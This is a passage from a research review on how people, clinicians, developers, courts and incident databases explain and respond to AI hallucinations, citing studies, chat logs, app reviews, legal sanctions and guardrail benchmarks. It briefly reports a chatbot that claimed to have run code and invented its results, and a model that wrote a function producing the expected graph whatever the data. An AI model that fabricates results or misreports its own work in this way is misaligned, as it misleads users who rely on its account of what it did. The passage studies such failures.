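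Technical experience affects how people interpret strange output. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense. People with a computer science background, or who already used language models regularly, saw the nonsense as an error. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, and some participants came to see the polite assistant as an "alien" or a possibly hostile being. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and today's users more often get plausible false answers than nonsense. Calling the output an error also doesn't explain its cause, so the experienced group may have been no better at choosing a fix.

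Technical knowledge helped less when people had to explain a particular answer. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, studied 16 regular users of AI search, who rated their own technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Most understood the system too abstractly to explain individual searches. Some thought of its information both as a mass of unsorted text and as an orderly database. Their confusion is understandable, because the researchers' prototypes combined a trained model with live web search. The participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and the study did not compare them with a less technical group.

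Each participant used four versions of the search tool. One showed only the answer, another added its sources, a third also added the search query the software had written, and the fourth also added a label saying whether the answer appeared in the sources. These additions helped only participants who already had a fairly complete understanding of the system, and made people less satisfied with it. A product team that adds source links to prevent errors may therefore help its expert users most. Other users may treat the links themselves as proof, as CNTI's interviewees did.

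An incomplete picture can also increase trust. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 21 people go through most of a hotel booking with two chatbots, then draw where their data went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an extension from Expedia. Participants had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, even though it involved an additional company. The study was about privacy, and everyone saw a successful booking confirmation, so it contains no explanations of errors. If a real booking failed, though, someone whose picture left out Expedia probably wouldn't think to ask Expedia.

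Knowing the subject seems to help more directly than knowing about AI. One of CNTI's interviewees asked about college football games and got last year's schedule. Another noticed that every linked article dated from early 2024. Both already knew the topic well, recognized that the information was old, and wrote a more specific prompt. They didn't need to know whether the outdated material came from the model's weights or from a search.

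### Whether people act on their explanations

A person can hold two explanations at once. One graduate worker in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* called the model untrustworthy because it was "just a mathematical framework" that produces words from probabilities. The same student thanked it, called it "he" and felt bad about being rude to it. Twenty of the 36 participants switched between seeing the model as a machine and seeing it as human. The explanation such a person gives an interviewer may not be the one that guides their next prompt.

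Whether people check an AI's answer may depend more on the answer than on how they think the AI works. CNTI's interviewees mostly checked when an answer contradicted what they expected or when a mistake would have serious consequences. A customer who assumes that shops allow 30 days for returns would have little reason to question a chatbot's answer of 30 days, whether she thinks the chatbot searches a database or predicts words.

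CNTI's researchers could watch some of this behavior because interviewees shared their screens while using a chatbot. Most other studies rely on people's memories, which are weak evidence here. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said they had received inaccurate information, but few could describe a specific instance. In the graduate workers' interviews, 31 of 36 said they verify answers outside the model, but this count doesn't measure how often they do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) instead looks for misconceptions in chat logs, which record what people typed, so their beliefs have to be inferred.

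Some people act on an explanation they have never tested. Most of Knor's participants had no experience of using AI for political information, but they expected errors and so avoided it. This protects them from false answers but also keeps them from finding out whether they are right about the errors. Knor's analysis is preliminary and based on field notes, so it can't show how widespread this avoidance is.

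Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on models that others have trained, and surveyed 86 more. These developers were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but often did too little about it while preparing a project and choosing a model, when changing course is probably easiest. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of concrete guidelines, along with poor documentation and gaps in knowledge. If they are right, a better theory of AI errors wouldn't be enough to change what these developers do.

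A memorable failure can change how someone uses a model even when the cause is unclear. The graduate student who had struggled with statistical code later found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because the model had written a function that generated the expected results. The student said that the model had produced what it "knew" the student wanted to see, while the researchers call the function a hallucination. Under either explanation, changing the data and checking whether the graph changes exposes the fault. The student now consults documentation first and the model last.

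Another graduate worker stopped using language models to find research papers because they kept returning fake ones, and sorting the real from the fake took as long as an ordinary search. Twenty-two of the 36 had stopped using the model for at least one task but still used it for others. Avoiding the model for a task protects them from its errors there, whatever the cause, but they also lose any help that a better model or a working search tool could give them.

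## What surveyed professionals call a hallucination and do about it

Specialists don't agree on what "hallucination" means either, so the students who used it for an incomplete answer weren't misusing a settled technical term. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) examined 103 papers from natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language software. Only 44 of the papers defined hallucination. The team counted 31 different combinations of features, such as being false, confident, nonsensical or unsupported by a source. Of the 103 papers, 87 measured hallucination, so at least 43 did so without defining it.

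The team also asked 171 people for their own definitions, which fell into 12 combinations of the same features. Most definitions concerned false facts or departures from the input, though one academic preferred to call the latter "inconsistency". About 12% of respondents connected hallucination with creativity. The paper describes the respondents as practitioners, but about 77% were academics and more than two-thirds worked directly on NLP, so the answers mainly show what specialists thought.

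The disagreement has continued. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, checked 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be 30 days", but only four said their own work did so. The two teams selected papers differently, so their figures can't show whether definitions have become more common.

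Inconsistent definitions make results hard to compare. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 studies in which people judged text for hallucinations. Definitions varied, and many studies didn't report the judges' instructions or how much the judges agreed. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, didn't combine the sources' figures, partly because their definitions differed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the same inconsistency across fields. A hospital that compares two products' "hallucination rates" may therefore be comparing different things.

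An official vocabulary may not help. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) is a draft addition to an international standard on AI terms. Its new definitions cover "token", "prompt" and "retrieval-augmented generation system" but not "hallucination", even though the draft states that retrieval "helps to mitigate hallucinations". The clothing shop's manager could read this and conclude that retrieval will fix her chatbot, even if its error came from a page it retrieved.

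### How the definition changes the verdict

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with an example in which a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but doesn't fit the passage, so a judge would call it a hallucination when comparing it with the passage but not when comparing it with the real world.

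The shop's chatbot presents the same difficulty. Suppose the current rule is 60 days, but the chatbot has retrieved last year's page, which says 30. Three common definitions would give different verdicts on its possible answers:

| Chatbot's answer | Hallucination as a false answer | Hallucination as a conflict with the retrieved page | Hallucination as a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" | Yes | No | Yes |
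| "You have 60 days" | No | Yes | No |
| "You have 14 days" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be 30 days" | Yes | No | No |
| "You can return it", with no deadline | No | No | No |

A filter that compares answers with the retrieved page would let "30 days" through and block the correct answer, "60 days". So the manager should ask what a hallucination detector compares answers with before buying it. None of the three definitions covers the last answer, which leaves out information and could lose the customer her refund.

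*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposes defining hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output. This separates it from errors a language model can make even when its internal model is right. The distinction may help researchers design tests, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only a wrong deadline, because either kind of error could have produced it.

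### The dispute over the name

In computer vision around 2000, researchers used "hallucination" as a positive term for adding plausible detail to a blurry image. The word later came to mean an error, and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 it spread into medicine, law and other fields. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) collected 333 definitions from 14 research databases and found no consistent use.

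They also describe two objections from psychiatry. One is that a language model has no senses, so it can't perceive something that isn't there. The other is that the metaphor stigmatizes people with schizophrenia by linking their symptoms to faulty software. The medical trade press article *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, from AuntMinnie, reports that the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton prefers "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that someone produces without meaning to deceive. But this word also comes from the study of mental illness and brain damage. Maleki and colleagues consider "fabrication" a better alternative, although one of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' respondents objected that it implies intent.

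Just over half of those respondents were content with "hallucination" or had no other term to offer. The paper reports that 40.46% "among the remaining responses" preferred "fabrication", which would be about 18% of all respondents. Kim and colleagues cite 40.46% as the share of all the researchers surveyed. The original wording is ambiguous, but 18% seems the more natural reading.

A new name could reduce stigma without making it easier to choose a safeguard. "Confabulation" suggests a gap in memory, so a user might supply the missing fact. "Fabrication" suggests invention, so a user might check that a cited source exists. Neither word fits a chatbot that accurately repeats an outdated page. Specialists also use the replacement words differently. Thornton wanted "confabulation" to replace "hallucination" altogether, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for one type of hallucination.

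### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether rewording the question can correct them. They take a question that a model answered wrongly and ask it again in different words, without adding hints. They also vary the instructions and the settings for choosing tokens. The results determine the label:

| Result across all versions | Label | What it suggests |
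|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | Semantic illusion | The model can reach the fact, so a change of wording or settings may help |
| No correct answer, and no sign of uncertainty | Confabulation | The model probably needs outside information or more training |
| No correct answer, but uncertainty at least once | Expressed uncertainty | The error isn't a hallucination |

The researchers tried 30 rewordings of each question and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. The correction methods worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which suggests that the labels capture a real difference.

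Specialists often skip this kind of test. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues checked, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of these (11% of the 91) had never tested whether different wording, instructions or settings would correct the error. These papers recommended a safeguard for a specific cause without ruling out a simpler fix, as the shop's manager did when she assumed that her chatbot had made up the rule.

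Rewording a question can show a developer with an answer key that the model can reach a fact, but it isn't a reliable way for a user to find that fact. For the typical question with a semantic illusion, only 17% of rewordings produced the correct answer with a Gemma model, and 13% with a Llama model. A user who tried ten versions would usually get only one or two correct answers, with nothing to mark which were correct.

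The labels can also mislead. If a chatbot keeps reading last year's policy page, every version may produce "30 days". The test would label this a confabulation, which implies that the model lacks the rule, so the manager might not look for the old page. And if the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty once, Kim and colleagues don't count the error as a hallucination, even if the original answer was confident and gave the customer no warning.

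### What clinicians blame and what they do

Between September and December 2024, researchers surveyed 75 people in medicine online about what causes hallucinations and what they did when they encountered one. Only 23 were doctors, although the researchers describe it as a clinician survey. Another 29 were medical researchers, and 15 were data scientists or analysts. Forty used AI tools every day, so the group may have had more experience with AI than most clinicians at the time.

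The abstract says 91.8% of respondents had encountered hallucinations, which doesn't match the 37 people counted in the results section. The two figures may use different cut-off points on the survey's five-point scale from "never" to "frequently". Respondents most often mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions) and data analysis (25), followed by drafting research papers (16) and diagnosing patients (15).

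Respondents could choose up to three causes from a list. They most often chose problems with training data, with 31 mentions each for "insufficient" and "biased" data. The table pairs each cause with a safeguard that would address it.

| Cause on the list | Mentions | Safeguard that would act on it | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient training data | 31 | Supply the missing facts, or train on more data | The user for single facts, otherwise the developer |
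| Biased training data | 31 | Correct the data or retrain the model | The developer |
| Limits of the model's architecture | 30 | Use or build a different model | The buyer or the developer |
| Lack of real-world context | 26 | Add details of the patient or setting | The user |
| Overconfidence in AI-generated responses | 24 | Show uncertainty, or teach users to doubt answers | The developer or the employer |
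| Inadequate transparency | 14 | Show sources and steps | The developer |

Respondents' actions had little to do with these causes. Fifty-one people (85% of those who answered) checked other sources. Twelve asked a colleague or expert, 11 ignored the error and moved on, and 11 stopped using AI for similar tasks. Only one person reported changing the prompt, although respondents mentioned "lack of real-world context" 26 times and users can often add context themselves.

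This mismatch may be sensible. A doctor can't retrain a model but can look up a dose, which catches a wrong dose whether biased data or a software bug caused it. When asked which safeguards mattered most, respondents also favored ones that work whatever the cause. Cross-checking got 10 mentions, human supervision 8, and improving the model's architecture and training 5.

The answer options also limited what people could report. The list of causes didn't include an unclear prompt, an outdated document, a lost instruction or a bug, although respondents could write in another cause. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a review of research on causes, includes ambiguous prompts, the method of choosing tokens and limits on context. The list of responses didn't include rewording the question. Most of the graduate workers in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* reworded their questions, so the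 single mention of rewording in the clinician survey probably reflects the missing option more than what clinicians do.

Some of the listed causes don't explain why a model produces a false statement. Poor transparency makes an error harder to trace, and it is unclear whether "overconfidence in AI-generated responses" refers to the model's tone or the user's trust. A hospital acting on that answer would have to choose between changing the product and training its staff.

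The questionnaire also used more than one meaning of hallucination. One question described it as "incorrect or fabricated information". The options for a later question, about why a hallucination might harm a patient, included leaving out patient information, giving outdated information and miscalculating. Someone who had encountered only omissions might have answered "never" to the first question unless they had read ahead to the later one.

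When doctors on the same project audited the errors that remained in tests of 11 models, they reached a different conclusion about the causes. They attributed 64% to 72% of the errors to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not gaps in knowledge. If they are right, adding missing facts would fix only a minority of those errors. But the errors came from test questions, not the respondents' own work, and the doctors assigned causes by reading the answers, without changing a suspected cause and running the model again.

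Medical publications may also give clinicians inaccurate explanations. *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025) attributes hallucinations to training data and to the way models generate text one token at a time. It also claims that a model bases each token on the previous one rather than on the whole sequence, but a model can draw on all the text in its current input. A doctor who believed this claim might see little point in adding a patient's history.

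### Asking about more than hallucinations

The company epocrates, which provides a medical reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians, about 70% of whom used AI at work. Those users were concerned about hallucinations, inconsistent performance and documentation errors as separate problems. They also wanted to know which sources a product used and who would be liable for its mistakes. Showing sources would help a doctor check a claim, but it wouldn't make a model's performance more consistent. Among AI users, 89% cited lack of trust as a problem, compared with 82% of all respondents. Using AI may have exposed users to more errors, but a survey taken at one time can't show that.

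Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, asked 193 people without professional AI experience to rate chatbot answers on several qualities. On a scale from −1 to +1, factual accuracy averaged 0.34, the reliability of sources 0.18 and honest presentation 0.09. A team that saw only a complaint about "hallucinations" might work on factual accuracy, even though these users were less satisfied with the other two. However, the participants wrote prompts designed to provoke errors, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so the ratings show only how reliable the chatbots seemed in difficult tests.

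Developers can act on more causes of AI errors than clinicians can, because they control the prompt, the search and the surrounding software. But Gao and colleagues found that developers lacked concrete guidelines, and telling them to "reduce hallucinations" wouldn't provide any, because it doesn't identify which part of the product to change.

### When doctors label the same answers

The researchers who ran the clinician survey also asked seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise to label errors independently. The annotators read five models' answers about 20 published hospital cases, classified each hallucination by type, and rated the risk to the patient.

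The researchers measured agreement with an index based on overlap. For two annotators, the basic calculation divides the number of labels they share by the number of different labels they used between them. If one chose "time" and "condition" and the other chose "time" and "medication", they would share one label out of three and score 0.33. Identical sets of labels would score 1. The average was 0.272 for the type of error and 0.347 for the level of risk. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two annotators typically shared only about a quarter of their error labels.

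Some of the disagreement came from annotators noticing different errors, rather than giving the same error different names. In one case, GPT-4o had put the events in a patient's history in order but left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, which was important for the diagnosis. One annotator noticed the omission and labelled it "Other Unsupported". A second labelled a problem with the dates of two doctor's visits "Condition Unsupported". A third thought that findings from the clinic and the emergency department appeared at the wrong times, and chose "Time Unsupported".

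The first annotator's label could also lead to the wrong safeguard. GPT-4o had left out the operation, so it hadn't made an unsupported claim about it. If the hospital saw many "unsupported" errors in its records, it might buy a filter that compares each sentence of a summary with the patient's file. The filter could approve every sentence and still miss the omission. To catch it, someone would have to start from the file and check that each important event appears in the summary.

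## What chat logs, app reviews, court filings and incident reports record

Interviews and questionnaires depend on what people remember and how researchers word the questions. Chat logs, app reviews, court decisions and news reports aren't produced for research, but researchers have searched them for AI errors and labelled what they found. These records show more of what happened, though they also miss failures. A court decision mentions an invented case only if someone noticed it, and most people who get a wrong answer from an app never write a review. The people who label the errors also rarely have access to the system that failed.

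### Requests that a chatbot couldn't carry out

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* draws on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that anonymous users had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and handled only text. It could not open web pages, run programs or look up earlier conversations. Its code is public, so the researchers could confirm these limits and look for requests that assumed an ability it lacked.

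The team started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Language models picked out likely cases and suggested labels, one researcher read every candidate, and three colleagues each rechecked 100. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained. Of these, 450 contained at least one possible misconception. A few contained more than one, so the counts below add up to 478.

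| What the request assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online material | 221 |
| Calculate like a calculator or algebra program | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce an image, a sound or another non-text result | 62 |
| Remember an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Use the user's own computer | 7 |
| Know about software newer than its training data | 6 |
| Erase the conversation on command | 5 |

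Some users lost time because they believed the chatbot could read web pages. One gave it a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyze the data. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it wrote the program using guessed column names, "Month", "Day" and "Hour". The file kept the date and time in a single column, and the program failed. When the user reported the error, the chatbot responded with instructions to check that the data had loaded correctly and that the columns existed. The user then looked for a fault in the data instead of in the guessed names. Pasting the first few lines of the file into the chat would have prevented the problem.

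People who thought the chatbot could run code received invented results. In one conversation, a user playing a chess-like game asked the model to call a random function to choose the rook's moves, and the model replied that the function had returned 3. Several turns later, after persistent questions, it described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". Invented results do more harm in ordinary programming, because someone who believes the model has tested a program may not test it themselves.

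The made-up column names were hallucinations in the narrow sense. A team that knew only this label might try to train a more accurate model, but training cannot give a model the contents of a file it has never seen. The model needed the file itself or a tool for opening links.

The chatbot often failed to correct these assumptions. By the researchers' approximate count, only 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot". The share was 63% when users wanted an image or other non-text result, but 25% when they wanted the chatbot to read something online. Of the IP addresses that sent a request to read online material, 18% sent another in a separate conversation. No address repeated a request for an image. The researchers suggest that users learn from failures they can see, and a missing picture is obvious while a summary of a page the chatbot hasn't read may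 look fine. However, people who were refused a picture may also have left for another service, and the logs don't show which explanation is right.

Some users were probably testing the chatbot rather than acting on a misconception, and others seem to have pasted in a whole homework assignment without thinking about which parts the chatbot could do. The researchers dropped several categories because the users' wording was too ambiguous. For example, someone who asks whether code will "work" may want the model to run it or only to read it. Few users repeated a prompt, so the researchers couldn't study how people explain changing answers. The rate of 450 out of 11,429 is also unreliable, because the models that screened the conversations may have missed cases.

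Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so most of these requests would be reasonable in some products and mistaken in others. The researchers recommend that products show their abilities and limits outside the conversation, because a model's description of its own abilities may be wrong. This safeguard addresses one specific cause, so it would have helped the user with the weather data but not the clothing shop's customer, whose chatbot may have read the wrong page.

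### Complaints in app reviews

For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected about 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, written between January 2022 and December 2024. They narrowed these down with keywords, and two researchers then read and labelled 1,000.

| Stage | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Collected | About 3,000,000 |
| Contained a term linked to AI features, such as "chatbot" or "answer" | About 350,000 |
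| Also contained a term suggesting an error, such as "made up" or "gibberish" | About 20,000 |
| Read by the researchers | 1,000 |
| Confirmed as reports of a hallucination | 350 |

The abstract gives the prevalence of hallucination reports as about 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000. This treats the 19,000 unread reviews as if none reported a hallucination. Among the 1,000 reviews the researchers read, the share was 35%.

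The paper gives two different accounts of how the team chose the 1,000 reviews, and which figure is closer to the truth depends on which account is correct. According to one passage, the team took a random sample from each category of app. If so, about 35% of the 20,000, or 7,000 reviews, would be hallucination reports. According to another, an algorithm ranked all 20,000 and the team read the top 1,000. In that case, reports are probably rarer among the unread reviews, and the total lies between 350 and 7,000. This range is 0.01% to 0.23% of all 3 million reviews, not counting any complaints that the keywords missed. None of these figures measures how often the apps made errors.

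Massenon and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about how many of the reviews their algorithm selected were genuine hallucination reports. It reports 65%, but its own count gives 35%. The 65% matches the share they rejected.

Reviewers described hallucinations in plain words. Terms that distinguished these reports from other reviews included "wrong" (150 uses), "incorrect" (120), "false" (95) and "made up" (70). But the team had searched for reviews using phrases such as "wrong info", "not true" and "made up", so these counts partly reflect the search. Neither the published list of search terms nor the seven types of hallucination covers answers that leave something out.

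The largest types were factual errors (38%), nonsensical or irrelevant output (25%) and fabricated information (15%). The rest were contradictions, endless repetition, changes of persona and malformed images. Massenon and colleagues sorted the reviews by what users described, and a user's folk theory can affect the description. A review from the shop's customer saying that the chatbot "gave me the wrong deadline" would probably count as a factual error, while one saying that it "made up a deadline" would probably count as fabricated information. Last year's policy page could be the cause in both cases.

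The paper's percentages are rough, because even its own examples don't always fit the categories it puts them in. It labels a complaint that the word "cat" was repeated ten times as nonsensical output, although it has a separate type for repetition. It labels a picture of a dog with five legs as fabricated information, although it has a type for malformed images.

Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features but reported no hallucinations. Users angry about a hallucination would plausibly give fewer stars, but the ranking algorithm also favored negative reviews and gave extra weight to low ratings. If the team read the top-ranked reviews, the ranking produced some of this difference.

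Massenon and colleagues suggest that developers respond to factual errors by having the model write questions about its own draft, answer them and correct the draft. Developers can't tell from an app review whether the model lacked the fact or had read a bad source, so they can't tell whether this would help. Massenon and colleagues recognize this problem for apps that use retrieval, and suggest treating a complaint about one as a reason to check the search as well as the model. Developers need the record of the conversation to do that, and an app review doesn't contain it.

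### Invented cases in court filings

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI errors. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to help extract and tag the details.

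By late November 2026, the database held 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October, when the total stood at 2,184:

| US entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
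| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 to 12 October | 361 |

People representing themselves account for about 59% of the US entries, so training lawyers would not address most of those cases. US entries make up about two-thirds of Charlotin's collection, but Robert notes that its coverage is strongest in the US because court records are easier to get there.

Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and only 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". But lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, or judges may no longer think every invented case is worth mentioning. Part of the decline may also disappear as he finds more cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November but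 held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to have been older decisions.

The database usually doesn't show which product caused an error. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". The rest name ChatGPT most often, but roughly 30 to 40 name products sold to lawyers, including research tools that use retrieval. A firm that blamed ChatGPT and banned it would still be exposed to errors from those products. Checking every citation against the original decision works whichever tool the lawyer used.

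Other counts also combine suspected and confirmed cases, including the total of 100 in the *UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, kept by a barrister (Lee, 2026). A court can easily establish that a cited case doesn't exist, but it is harder to prove that a language model invented it unless the person who cited it admits to using one.

### Real cases that don't support the argument

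Charlotin labels the errors in a filing as fabricated material, false quotations or misrepresentations of real material. Fabricated citations were the most common error up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The same filing can contain all three. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious, lists ten pieces of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation.

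When the court in *Mata* questioned the cases the lawyers had cited, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The lawyers had gone back to the system that made the error, as did the engineering students who asked a model to name its sources.

Courts have responded with different rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule in one US state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement that an authority exist is clear, and a lookup tool can check it in seconds. But "accurately cited" could mean only that the name, volume and page number are right, or also that the filing describes the decision correctly. A lawyer who takes the narrower meaning could honestly say they had complied and still misdescribe a case.

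*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains what each check can catch. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free lookup tool, and says the tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the argument. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests automated citation checkers, adds mismatched names and false quotations to the list of errors. The table combines both sources.

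| Error | Does confirming that the case exists catch it? | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Yes | Looking up the citation |
| The name belongs to one real case and the citation to another | Only if the lawyer compares them | Opening the case at that citation |
| The quotation isn't in the decision | No | Searching the decision for the words |
| The decision doesn't support the point | No | Reading the decision |
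| A later court has overturned the decision | No | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The filing concedes a point or drops a good argument | No | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes drop arguments or concede points unnecessarily when they write legal briefs, although the cases they cite are real. If models invent fewer cases but keep making these mistakes, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of bad filings. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes asking whether a source has the authority to support a particular legal claim. A dissenting opinion, for instance, may be real and correctly quoted, but it doesn't establish what the law is.

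Some lawyers have corrected only the part of an error that a court pointed out. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the law in place. The cited cases were real, so a lookup tool would have passed every one. The lawyer's firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

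A federal court in Oregon dealt with a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported. The court ruled that this did not count as a correction, and the penalties eventually reached about $110,000. In both cases, the lawyers treated only the invented text as a problem, although the argument built on it was also wrong.

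Certification rules may still be useful, because a lawyer who has to sign a statement may be more likely to open the cases they cite. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm whose lawyers it had sanctioned. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region and decided against it, but in February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 under existing duties. Charlotin's database can't show which approach prevents more errors because, as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. A court with few entries may have careful lawyers or less attentive judges.

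### How incident databases label causes

Incident databases collect reports of failures in many fields, mostly from the news. The OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to write summaries. Its entry *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) concerns Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which contained fabricated and misattributed quotations generated by ChatGPT and Claude. The entry attributes the harm to the systems' "malfunction (hallucination of quotes)", which restates the error without explaining it. A publisher couldn't tell from the entry whether the models had invented the words or attached real words to the wrong speaker, or why nobody compared the quotations with their sources.

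In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), Pittaras and McGregor proposed a way to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Outsiders nearly always know what a failed system was for and can often find out what technology it used, but they seldom know why it failed. Annotators therefore record a technical cause as "known" only when the evidence establishes it, and as "potential" when an expert merely considers it plausible.

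Under this system, an annotator who had seen only the coat customer's conversation could list an outdated page and a gap in the model's knowledge as potential causes. Neither would count as known until someone with access to the chatbot had tested it. A shop reading the entry would see that it still had to run that test before choosing a safeguard.

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites, and kept 68 in which a text chatbot had misbehaved and a substantial part of the conversation was public. They attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse by users and 9% to technical flaws. A conversation may show deliberate abuse, but it usually doesn't show why a chatbot gave a false answer, and the paper doesn't explain how the team assigned causes. The dataset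 records the type of harm but not the cause, so other researchers can't check these figures case by case.

The collection also over-represents failures that people found shocking or funny enough to publish. A less striking error, such as a chatbot giving customers the wrong return deadline, would probably never appear. Damage to the company's reputation was the main harm in 87% of the incidents, as expected when every incident became public.

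### Replaying the failures through filters

Le Jeune and colleagues then tested whether existing guardrails would have stopped these 68 failures. They rewrote each conversation to remove the misbehavior and ran both versions through ten moderation systems. They also gave three general-purpose language models a description of ten types of harm and asked them to judge each conversation. A good filter would flag all 68 original conversations and none of the rewritten ones.

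| System | Failures detected, out of 68 | False alarms, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
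| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o, with the study's categories | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the study's categories | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the study's categories | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The false-alarm percentages here are shares of the 68 corrected conversations. The paper's percentages, 40% for LLM Guard and 3% for Azure, are instead shares of everything each system flagged. They measure how often a flag was mistaken in a test where half of the conversations were bad.

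Content filters miss many of these failures because they flag language that seems harmful, such as threats, slurs or instructions for a crime. More than a third of the incidents involved false or misleading information, which often looks harmless. "You have 30 days to return your coat" and "You have 60 days to return your coat" are both polite, and a filter can't identify the false one without the shop's current rule. Le Jeune and colleagues also note that many of the systems judged messages one at a time, so they could miss a problem that emerged over several turns. They add that general filters don't include a particular company's rules about what its chatbot must not promise.

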